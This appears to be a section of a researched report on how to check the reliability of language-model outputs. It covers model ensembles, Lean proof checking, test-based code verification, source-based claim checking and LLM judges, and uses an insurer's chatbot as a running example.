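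This method can miss small but important differences. A contract summary with 60 days' notice is almost identical to one with 30, so the error may have little effect on a similarity score. Fang and colleagues usefully warn that repeated drafts from the same model can share errors. They consider four models that each err 10% of the time and a system that fails if at least 70% of the drafts are wrong. The risk of failure is about one in 100 million if all drafts are independent, but one in 10,000 if drafts from the same model have an error correlation of 0.5. The second figure still assumes that the four models are independent of each other, so the real risk is probably higher.

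### What 78 questions can show

*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) reports that requiring three models to agree raised precision from 73.1% to 95.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions, with answers, for India's civil service examination, and human experts found 57 correct. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered every question separately, and the system approved a question only if all three agreed. It approved 45, of which 43 were correct.

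The 95.6% is therefore 43 out of 45, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.2% to 98.8%. Two approved questions were wrong, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. An examination board might accept 1% but would hardly accept 15%. One more error would have raised the measured failure rate from 4.4% to 6.7%.

The sample is also too small to show whether the third model was worth adding. Two models approved 49 questions, 3 of them wrong, for a precision of 93.9%. Adding the third removed one wrong question and three correct ones from the approved set. Naik found no significant difference between the two-model and three-model panels.

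The improvement over 73.1% is large enough to be real, but the system achieved it by rejecting 33 questions, of which 19 were wrong and 14 were correct. Naik's table reverses these two figures, which can't be right because 19 rejected and 43 approved would make 62 correct questions, not 57. The error makes the filter look worse than it was, because it caught 19 of the 21 wrong questions.

### Why the headlines disagree

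Whether voting appears to help depends on the baseline. In the Colombian law test, the vote of 15 models was about ten percentage points better than the average member and six points worse than the best. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, tested three small models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Kallem trained a program to choose among the models' answers, using clues such as how similar the answers were and how accurate each model had been. The program was 4.6 points more accurate than the best model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, so the vote was again worse than the best model, this time by 3.5 points.

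Even within one study, whether an ensemble appears to help can depend on which model it is compared with. On a programming test, Liu grouped programs that behaved identically and chose one from the largest group. The chosen program was correct 90.9% of the time, while the four individual models scored between 81.1% and 93.3%. The ensemble therefore scored 9.8 points higher than the weakest model but 2.4 points lower than the strongest.

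| Experiment | Compared with | Change in accuracy | Yield | Calls or cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, AIME-2024 | 12 samples of one model | +20 points | 100% | 15 calls |
| Till and colleagues, strong and even teams | Best member | +1.3% (relative) | 100% | about 40 calls |
| Till and colleagues, same teams | Worst member | +9.7% (relative) | 100% | about 40 calls |
| Goel and colleagues, Claude on GPQA | One answer from Claude | +4 points | 100% | 40 times the cost |
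| Kallem, majority vote | Best member | −3.5 points | 100% | 3 calls |
| Naik, three models | All questions, unfiltered | +22 points | 58% | 3 calls to check |

Naik's result looks the most impressive partly because it is the only one in the table with a yield below 100%. The share of wrong questions fell from 27% to 4%, but the number of correct questions also fell, from 57 to 43. This would suit a company that discards rejected questions and can easily write more, but one that needs every question answered would have to pay people to deal with the 33 rejected questions.

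The number of calls matters when comparing a panel of four models with a single answer, because a developer could spend the same money on sampling the best model four times, letting it reason for longer or buying a stronger one. Till and colleagues control for the number of samples, and Liu shows that more samples of a weaker model would not have matched the panel. Goel and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised the cost of a Claude answer by 70% but its accuracy on GPQA by only half a percentage point. Adding FINCH-ZK to the longer reasoning brought accuracy to 80.3%.

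Till and colleagues argue that the median member is a fair baseline because developers often do not know in advance which model will be best. This argument is weak for the insurer, because it needs a few hundred graded questions anyway to estimate the shared-error floor. The same questions would show which model is best, or that the leading ones are too close for the choice to matter. The insurer could then compare its chosen model with a panel at the same cost, setting both to abstain on the same share of questions.

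## Experiments with proof checkers, software tests and source checks

When every model on a panel makes the same mistake, a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion can still catch it. Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof. Software tests miss mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and a comparison with a source is only as reliable as the source. With all three methods, much of the remaining risk is that the program checked something other than what the user meant.

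### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is the closest thing to a perfect verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Since the false acceptance rate is practically zero, retrying doesn't increase errors as it does with an imperfect judge. If the checker fails to confirm a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the system usually just needs to try again.

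On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. It also released Lean code for many of the proofs and planned to add more, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), so it delivered a full or partial solution to roughly 9% of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

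OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code.

This is weaker evidence for proof checking than it looks, because the three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have landed in manuscripts without Lean code about 55% of the time. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 other papers that needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level.

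### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version accidentally allowed any two positive whole numbers, a one-line proof would pass. The theorem would be true but useless, and no error message would appear. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI release, describes this kind of mistake as silent.

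In the October release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, had code that never stated the paper's main theorem, according to a count by Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the 38 theorems may all be correct. But anyone who took Lean code as proof of the main theorem would have been relying on an unchecked argument in those cases.

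Lean code can also contain shortcuts. The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and "native_decide" relies on the compiler, a larger and less thoroughly examined program, for part of the checking. noze found neither command in the main files of the ten earlier results. A simple search can detect such commands, but comparing a formal statement with the original conjecture requires a mathematician. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the October results matched the original conjectures, and in mid-November Xena wrote that in many cases the necessary tests had still not been done systematically. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean's kernel, but regards Lean code as important evidence once it has passed those tests.

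Even so, the checker saves reviewers a great deal of work, because they can read the theorem and its definitions closely and let the kernel check a long proof. This works only when someone can express the question formally, which rules out most of what people ask language models.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

A software test can show that a program works on the inputs tested, but the program may still fail on others.

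Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a limited set of tests, and other researchers had written much fuller tests for the same tasks. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They then ran the fuller tests on the programs that passed the limited ones, and counted each program that failed as a false pass.

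Weaker models produced more false passes. Among programs that passed the limited tests, the share that were correct rose almost in a straight line with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. This limits how much a cheap, weak model can gain by trying again. If 85% of its passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 88% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it writes. Several models in the experiment were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

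One program with a false pass was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the limited tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was correct on small inputs but too slow on large ones. Programs with false passes also tended to be harder to read and to break naming instructions. Most of the difference between models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that improving those tests would help more than generating more programs.

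### How many attempts to allow

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost a fixed number of points, and a task on which nothing passed earned 0. They replayed the 200 attempts per HumanEval task in random order 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every possible limit on the number of attempts.

When the penalty for a false pass was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. At a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so the developer would do better not to use the model at all. These results assume that computing is free, so false passes are the only reason to limit attempts.

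As with the insurer's retries, answers accepted on later attempts are less reliable. If a share $r$ of the answers accepted on a particular attempt are right, and a wrong one does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting them is worthwhile on average only if

$$r - c(1-r) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At $c = 4$, at least 80% of the answers accepted on that attempt must be right. The same rule applies to the insurer with easy and hard questions. Of the answers its judge first accepts on the second attempt, 13% are wrong, compared with 42% on the third. At $c = 4$, the insurer should therefore allow a second attempt and send the question to a person if the judge rejects that one too. At $c = 8$, it should stop after the first attempt.

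The experiments date from 2024 and used models such as Llama 3.1 and the older Code Llama, so the exact limits are a poor guide to current models. The limits also varied at the time, because for some models false passes rose slowly, and when errors did little harm the best limit was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. In one respect the experiment was easier than real use, because people had written the tests and the tests never rejected a correct program. Developers who have a model write the tests risk both false passes and rejections of correct programs.

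### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, an automatic checker often compares only the final answer with a key. To study what this misses, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check each step of solutions with correct final answers and mark those with flawed reasoning. The problems came from three tests of increasing difficulty, and the solutions came from open models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math families.

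Two of the model's solutions reached the right answer despite faulty steps. In one, the model added the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1, and got 3.318 instead of 3.847. In the other, it assumed three values of an unknown function without justification.

Generating more candidate solutions raised accuracy under both human and automatic grading, but did not close the gap between the two. The gap also remained when a second model guided the search step by step. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of those marked correct on harder tests. They were also especially common when a problem counted as solved if any of many attempts reached the right answer, so this popular measure exaggerates how much a model could gain from a better way to choose among its attempts.

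General models produced more flawed solutions than models trained for mathematics, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did worse than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Part of that difference may be a matter of presentation, because Wang and colleagues count a solution as flawed if it skips essential steps, and Llama skipped steps more often. A skipped step leaves out a justification but isn't necessarily false. Skipped steps could also mean that the model remembered the answer from its training text, since some of the problems came from public competitions as far back as 2022.

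Whether a flawed solution with the right final answer counts as a failure depends on how the user will use it. It is good enough for someone who needs only the number, but a student who copies the method, or an engineer who applies it to new figures, is relying on a wrong method that happened to work once. Majority voting also misses flawed reasoning when it compares only final answers. If the insurer's system calculates a payout correctly but cites the wrong clause, a vote on the amount will not catch the error.

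### Checking text claim by claim

Most prose can't be checked with a proof or a test, so a verifier has to compare it with documents. Because long answers mix true and false statements, the usual method first splits them into separate claims. Suppose the insurer's model writes, "Your policy covers burst pipes up to £10,000 if you report the damage within 30 days." The system turns this into three claims, about the coverage, the limit and the deadline. It then searches for relevant passages and decides whether they support each claim, contradict it or do neither.

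*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this method popular. The researchers split biographies written by ChatGPT into short claims and found that Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches run by a language model. Their system agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found the system right in 76. If that sample is typical, the system was wrong on about 7% of all claims, plus any on which it and the raters made the same mistake.

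A cited source may not support the claim it is attached to. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check answers to 800 medical questions against the pages cited. The checker agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread evenly and independently, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. More than half of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have been clustered. Withholding the worst answers would therefore remove many unsupported statements while moderately reducing the number of answers given.

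Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. A claim such as "he won the prize in 1998" can't be checked until the system works out who "he" is. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports that 99% of the claims its method extracted followed from the original sentence. That figure measures only the splitting, not whether the claims were true.

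A passage can also be false even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies biographies that combine facts about different people with the same name. Each sentence matches some source, so the whole text passes a claim-by-claim check. The insurer would have the same problem if an answer combined the coverage from one customer's policy with the limit from another's.

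The insurer can avoid some of these errors in amounts, dates and identifiers by using ordinary software. A program extracts the £10,000, looks up the limit in the customer's record and compares the two numbers. The comparison gives the same result every time, and it can't treat £1,000 as equal to £10,000. The program still has to find the right record and field, and if a language model chooses them, it can choose the wrong ones.

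### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks extend this kind of exact comparison to rules. A customer uploads a document such as an insurance policy, and a language model translates it into formal logic for people to review and correct. When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same logic. A solver, a program that works out what a set of rules implies, then checks the answer against the rules.

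Say the policy covers water damage if the customer reports it within 30 days and it did not develop gradually:

$$(\text{days} \le 30) \land \neg\,\text{gradual} \rightarrow \text{covered}$$

A customer reports a sudden leak after 20 days, and the chatbot answers that the damage is covered. To test the answer, the solver assumes that the damage is not covered. This assumption contradicts the rule and the facts, so the answer is valid. If the customer had not mentioned whether the leak was sudden, the solver would find no contradiction, because the damage might or might not be covered.

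| Result | Meaning | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts imply the answer | Deliver it |
| Invalid | They contradict the answer | Withhold or rewrite it |
| Satisfiable | The answer may be true, but something is missing | Ask the customer for more information |
| Impossible | The stated facts or the rules conflict | Pass the case to a person |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations into logic disagree | Rephrase the question or pass it on |

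When Amazon made the product generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is a best case, and accuracy alone does not determine the failure rate. Suppose the checks process 1,000 of the insurer's answers, 100 of them wrong, and reach the wrong verdict on 10, which is 99% accuracy. If all 10 are right answers that the checks reject, no wrong answer is delivered. If all 10 are wrong answers that the checks accept, the false acceptance rate is 10% and about 1.1% of delivered answers are wrong.

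Amazon researchers published a more informative figure later that year. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 99% "soundness", meaning that the method almost never marks an invalid statement as valid. To achieve this, the system translates each statement several times and checks that the translations are logically equivalent. This strict requirement also reduces the number of statements the system validates.

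The solver makes practically no logical errors, so mistakes come mainly from the translations. If a policy uses "flood" in a special legal sense and every translation uses the everyday meaning, the translations will match and the solver will reach the wrong conclusion. The verdict also applies only to the parts of an answer that the system translated. A valid verdict on the coverage is no evidence for an untranslated remark about how quickly the insurer will pay.

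### When the source is wrong, missing or silent

If 2% of the insurer's questions depend on outdated policy records, a model that copies the records perfectly will answer those questions incorrectly, and a perfect check against the records will accept the answers. Adding models doesn't help, because they all read the same records and agree. The check may even reject a correct answer from a model that learned the current rule elsewhere. To reduce these errors, the insurer has to keep its records up to date.

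A search can also miss a relevant passage. If it finds nothing, the system may withhold a correct answer, which lowers the yield. Finding a general rule without its exception is more dangerous. For example, the search may find a passage stating that the policy covers water damage, which supports the chatbot's answer, but miss the exclusion for gradual leaks twenty pages later.

The insurer has to decide whether to deliver claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose an accurate source supports 850 of 1,000 claims, contradicts 30 and doesn't address the other 120, of which 40 are false. If the insurer delivers every claim that the source doesn't contradict, 40 of the 970 delivered claims are wrong, a failure rate of 4.1% at a yield of 97%. If it delivers only supported claims, the failure rate in this example falls to zero, but the yield drops to 85% and the insurer withholds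 80 true claims.

Tiered retrieval can recover some of those claims. The system searches the most authoritative source first, such as the customer's own policy, and turns to the insurer's general guidance or the web only if it finds no answer. Each further tier settles more claims but tends to be less reliable or less specific to the customer. The insurer might accept a web page as evidence for a boiler's usual lifetime but refuse to deliver any statement about coverage that the customer's own policy doesn't support.

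## Tests of LLM judges against human labels

Developers use LLM judges mainly to check prose that ordinary software can't. Researchers test the judges on answers that people have labelled right or wrong. In these tests, judges accept from under 1% to over 90% of wrong answers, depending on the task and the model. Panels of judges rarely do better than their best member.

### Why agreement can mislead

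Suppose the insurer's staff label 1,000 answers and find 50 of them wrong. They then try two judges on the same answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 950 of 950 | 890 of 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Agreement with staff | 95% | 93% |
| Failure rate per delivered answer | 5% | 1.1% |

Judge A agrees with the staff more often, even though it accepts every answer and so catches no errors. When errors are rare, agreement mostly measures how often a judge accepts correct answers. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), for example, reports that SAC3, an automatic detector, reached 86% to 90% accuracy on a mental-health chatbot's replies by passing every one.

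A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number at random. Judge A's kappa is 0. For Judge B, $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, so kappa is $0.07/0.14$, or 0.5.

Many papers instead report recall, the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and precision, the share of rejected answers that are wrong. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Judge B has a recall of 80%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 0.53. If half the test answers had been wrong, its F1 would have been 0.86. The true and false acceptance rates don't depend on how common errors are, so they are more useful for predicting how a judge will perform on other sets of answers.

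Measuring the false acceptance rate precisely requires many wrong answers. If the insurer's test set contained only 25 wrong answers and the judge accepted 5, the measured rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. Researchers therefore often add wrong answers, sometimes by having a model write them, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make in actual use.

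### Where judges do well and badly

Judges can be very good at questions with well-known answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini as a judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It accepted 4 of 873 wrong answers, or 0.5%, and rejected 8.5% of right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen it in training.

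On legal questions, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones. It agreed with human raters on 88% of answers, but nearly all the disagreements were rejections of right answers, so the agreement rate understates how well the judge would work as a filter. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge looking for invented software packages and functions caught 93% of the cases that people had labelled as hallucinations. The researchers had re-examined their labels where the judge disagreed, but not where it agreed, so they may have missed errors that they and the judge both made.

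*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared 37 general-purpose models and five prompts on up to 534 labelled items. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well. The 12 best models repeated at least 95% of their verdicts over five runs.

These results are encouraging, but only 68 of the items tested whether an answer was true, and the judge had a reference answer for those. Most of the others concerned harmful content, private information or attacks on a model. One person labelled all the items, and about half were positive cases. A judge that errs on 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would have an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test. On the insurer's 1,000 answers, it would catch 48 of the 50 wrong ones but also reject 38 right ones, so its F1 would drop to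 0.71.

LLM judges did far worse on the chatbot replies in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Judges from OpenAI's GPT family missed 91% of the hallucinations in one set of replies, and the same approach missed 98% in another. The paper attributes this to a lack of guidance on what to look for in therapeutic conversations. A detector that drew on human expertise had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.17 for the judges.

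*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, found a similar spread across medicine as a whole. Agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies that reported it. One study had 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. Judges did better on narrow factual checks than on broad assessments. They agreed with experts on 89% of individual statements about patients' hospital stays, but on 73% of ratings of mental-health counselling.

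In another study from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 when researchers had altered them. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary material and badly on the errors it is supposed to find. In a different study from the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so the choice of human standard can change the result considerably.

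### Hallucinations in real conversations

Most tests use questions that researchers chose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead used 400 conversations that people had with 25 models in 2023. Annotators labelled 800 replies and found hallucinations in 251, or 31%. The study then tested whether six open models could detect the hallucinations without any source or search results.

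The best detector, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64. It caught 65% of the hallucinations, and its precision of 63% implies that it wrongly rejected about 17% of the good replies. Used as a filter, it would have delivered 68% of the replies and cut the failure rate from 31% of all replies to about 16% of those delivered. Gemma-3-27B caught 72% of the hallucinations but raised more false alarms.

Ren and colleagues also combined three or five detectors by majority vote. These ensembles had F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.63, and none beat the best single model on precision, recall or F1. The researchers suspect that the detectors made the same mistakes. Weak detectors are another possible reason, since three of the five models in the larger ensemble had F1 scores of about 0.51.

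The labels were uncertain. Three annotators labelled the first half of the conversations, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.59, and one person labelled the rest. When the researchers scored the annotators against one another as if they were detectors, the average F1 was 0.74, so the best model's 0.64 is better than it looks. The annotators also defined hallucination broadly, and counted a harmless description of amphetamine as one because the user had asked how to make the drug. About a third of the cases they marked were mismatches with the user's request. A judge that missed such mismatches may still have been good at spotting false statements.

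Human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers re-examined summaries from two sets where the original label and a model's verdict conflicted. They decided that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of these cases in one set and 73% in the other. The models' measured accuracy rose with the new labels. But nobody re-examined the summaries on which the labels and models agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained.

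### Missing support is harder to spot than contradiction

An LLM judge that has the source doesn't need to know the facts, but it can still accept claims that the source doesn't support. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured this with PARCEL, a test made from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short description of what the court decided. The researchers had a language model write 849 such descriptions that the decisions supported, then produce altered versions that either contradicted the decision or added something it didn't mention. This gave 3,396 claims in all. Seven models read each full decision and classified the claims as supported, refuted or not found.

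On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims but 15.4% of those the decision did not address.

| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Unaddressed claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | about 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% | about 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% | about 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% | about 2% |
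| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | about 11% |

A model can detect a contradiction by finding the conflicting text, such as the word "affirmed" where the claim has "reversed". It has to consider the whole document to establish that something is missing. The hardest claims cited a relevant precedent that did not appear in the decision. Llama classified only 24% of these correctly, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the test.

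Models also filled gaps from their own legal knowledge. One claim described a conviction as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section number of the traffic law, but many models marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, although they accept that the description is legally accurate. A lawyer might consider it a fair paraphrase. The labels follow from how the model was told to write the claims, and no human annotators checked them, so some of the 15.4% may be labels a lawyer would dispute.

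At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.7% of the 3,396 claims, so a majority vote would have been right on roughly 95%, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was right on 97%. Demir and Canbaz suggest that majority voting could substantially reduce the risk, but their figures don't support this for the best model. A unanimity rule looks much better. All seven models were wrong on only 8 claims, so a system that accepted only claims all seven marked as supported would pass at most 8 of the 2,547 unsupported claims, or 0.3%. It would also reject between 11% and 16% of the supported ones, mostly because of Llama.

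### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli ran the most detailed test of a panel. Nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, came from seven model families, and each answered 1,000 items from three datasets. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like checking a claim against a source. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

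In RewardBench, the fourth dataset in the table, judges choose the better of two replies, and each choice has a fixed correct answer. The last column shows how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
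| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best member by only two items in 1,000. On the other datasets, it scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI.

Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and the other four added only 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference, while asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much either, since the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. More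 sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one method that did better on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, about 99.98% of their unanimous answers would have been right. The 29 items on which they all gave the same wrong answer are the panel's shared-error floor, 2.9% of all items. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all give the same answer.

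One fair objection is that people also disagree about many of these items. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from the most disputed part of each dataset. If 48 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges that give the second label haven't clearly made a mistake. Of the 51 MNLI items on which every judge was wrong, 22 had a "correct" label that fewer than half of the people chose.

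In reply, Kohli points to the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. Even on these, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes, and they provided 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers do not depend on a vote. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three disputed datasets, about twice as many as the judges.

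This answers the objection for correlation, but not for the MNLI accuracy figures, and the 9.1% error rate on unanimous items probably includes some defensible verdicts. Kohli's benchmark for independent judges allows for items that people find hard but not for items that only models find hard, and this omission may explain much of the remaining gap. If so, the models' shared difficulty with those items would still be a reason to distrust a unanimous panel.

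### Simple grading prompts

A developer who gains little from adding judges might try a more elaborate prompt. In the RAND research report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods on four sets of open-ended work that experts had graded. The sets covered persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to make models produce harmful content. The simplest method gave the judge one rubric, a written description of what each score means. The other methods split the rubric into separate criteria, turned it into a checklist, had a model rewrite it, or used software to optimise the prompt.

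The single rubric beat the complex methods. It reduced the average difference from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the researchers' baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results, and automatic optimisation often fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. The checklist sometimes helped smaller models. In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and cost less than a thousandth as much, although the human comparison was a small pilot.

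None of the four tasks was to detect hallucinations. Dev and colleagues urge developers to check their graders against experts before using them. Biskupski and Kleber found that detailed instructions and worked reasoning helped most larger models but not most smaller ones.

Even so, a judge's errors depend on how its prompt is worded. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared judges' verdicts under different prompts with human labels. With one prompt, GPT-5.4 mostly erred by flagging correct answers as hallucinations, and with another it did so less often. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, went from that kind of error to mostly missing hallucinations. A false acceptance rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and the insurer would have to measure it again after changing either.

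### Known biases

A judge may favour answers from its own model family, which adds to the problem that judges can inflate the scores of weaker models. It may prefer a familiar style, or it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the answer and so miss the error. Hiding that model's name doesn't fill those gaps. A judge from another developer may help, but Kohli's results for Claude and Gemini show that it can make the same mistakes.

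Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, which is a problem for catching hallucinations because an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. Checking one claim at a time removes most of the difference in length.

Fluent writing causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe judges that rewarded well-written text despite factual errors, or treated a confident tone as a sign of competence. Hallucinations are usually fluent and confident, so this bias raises the false acceptance rate for errors that people also find hardest to notice. On summaries of medical records, some judges' scores matched experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore, a simple measure of text similarity. Judges can also hallucinate, inventing flaws in an answer or changing the task they were asked to assess.

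When a judge compares two answers, their order also affects its choice. All nine of Kohli's judges slightly favoured the first answer, despite a warning against this in the prompt. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

### What helps

Judging an answer is easier with a reference answer, because the judge can compare the two instead of relying on its own knowledge, but the insurer will rarely have a reference outside testing. A reference also doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. Goel and colleagues' judge approved wrong answers even though it had reference explanations.

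Narrow questions help too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5-72B agreed well with experts when it marked short science answers right or wrong, but less well when the scale had more levels. This is compatible with RAND's finding about separate criteria, because an essay's quality depends on how its parts work together, whereas a judge can answer "Does the policy set a limit of £10,000?" without considering the rest of the reply.

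That question also requires the policy to be in the prompt. PARCEL shows that evidence lets good judges catch most false claims, but that they may also add facts from memory. The insurer could require the judge to quote the passage that supports each claim, and use ordinary software to check that the quotation appears in the policy. The software would catch an invented passage but not a genuine one that is irrelevant. Asking the judge to review its own verdict is a poor substitute, since this made nearly every combination of model and prompt worse in Biskupski and Kleber's tests.

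Finally, a system can send doubtful cases to people. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign of doubt even when their errors are correlated. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. If people reviewed every item on which the judges disagreed, and were always right, they would remove 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to review 681 of the 1,000 items. The other 29 errors were unanimous, and the insurer would find them only by also checking a random sample of the answers that every judge accepted.

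## Experiments with prompt refinement and adversarial training

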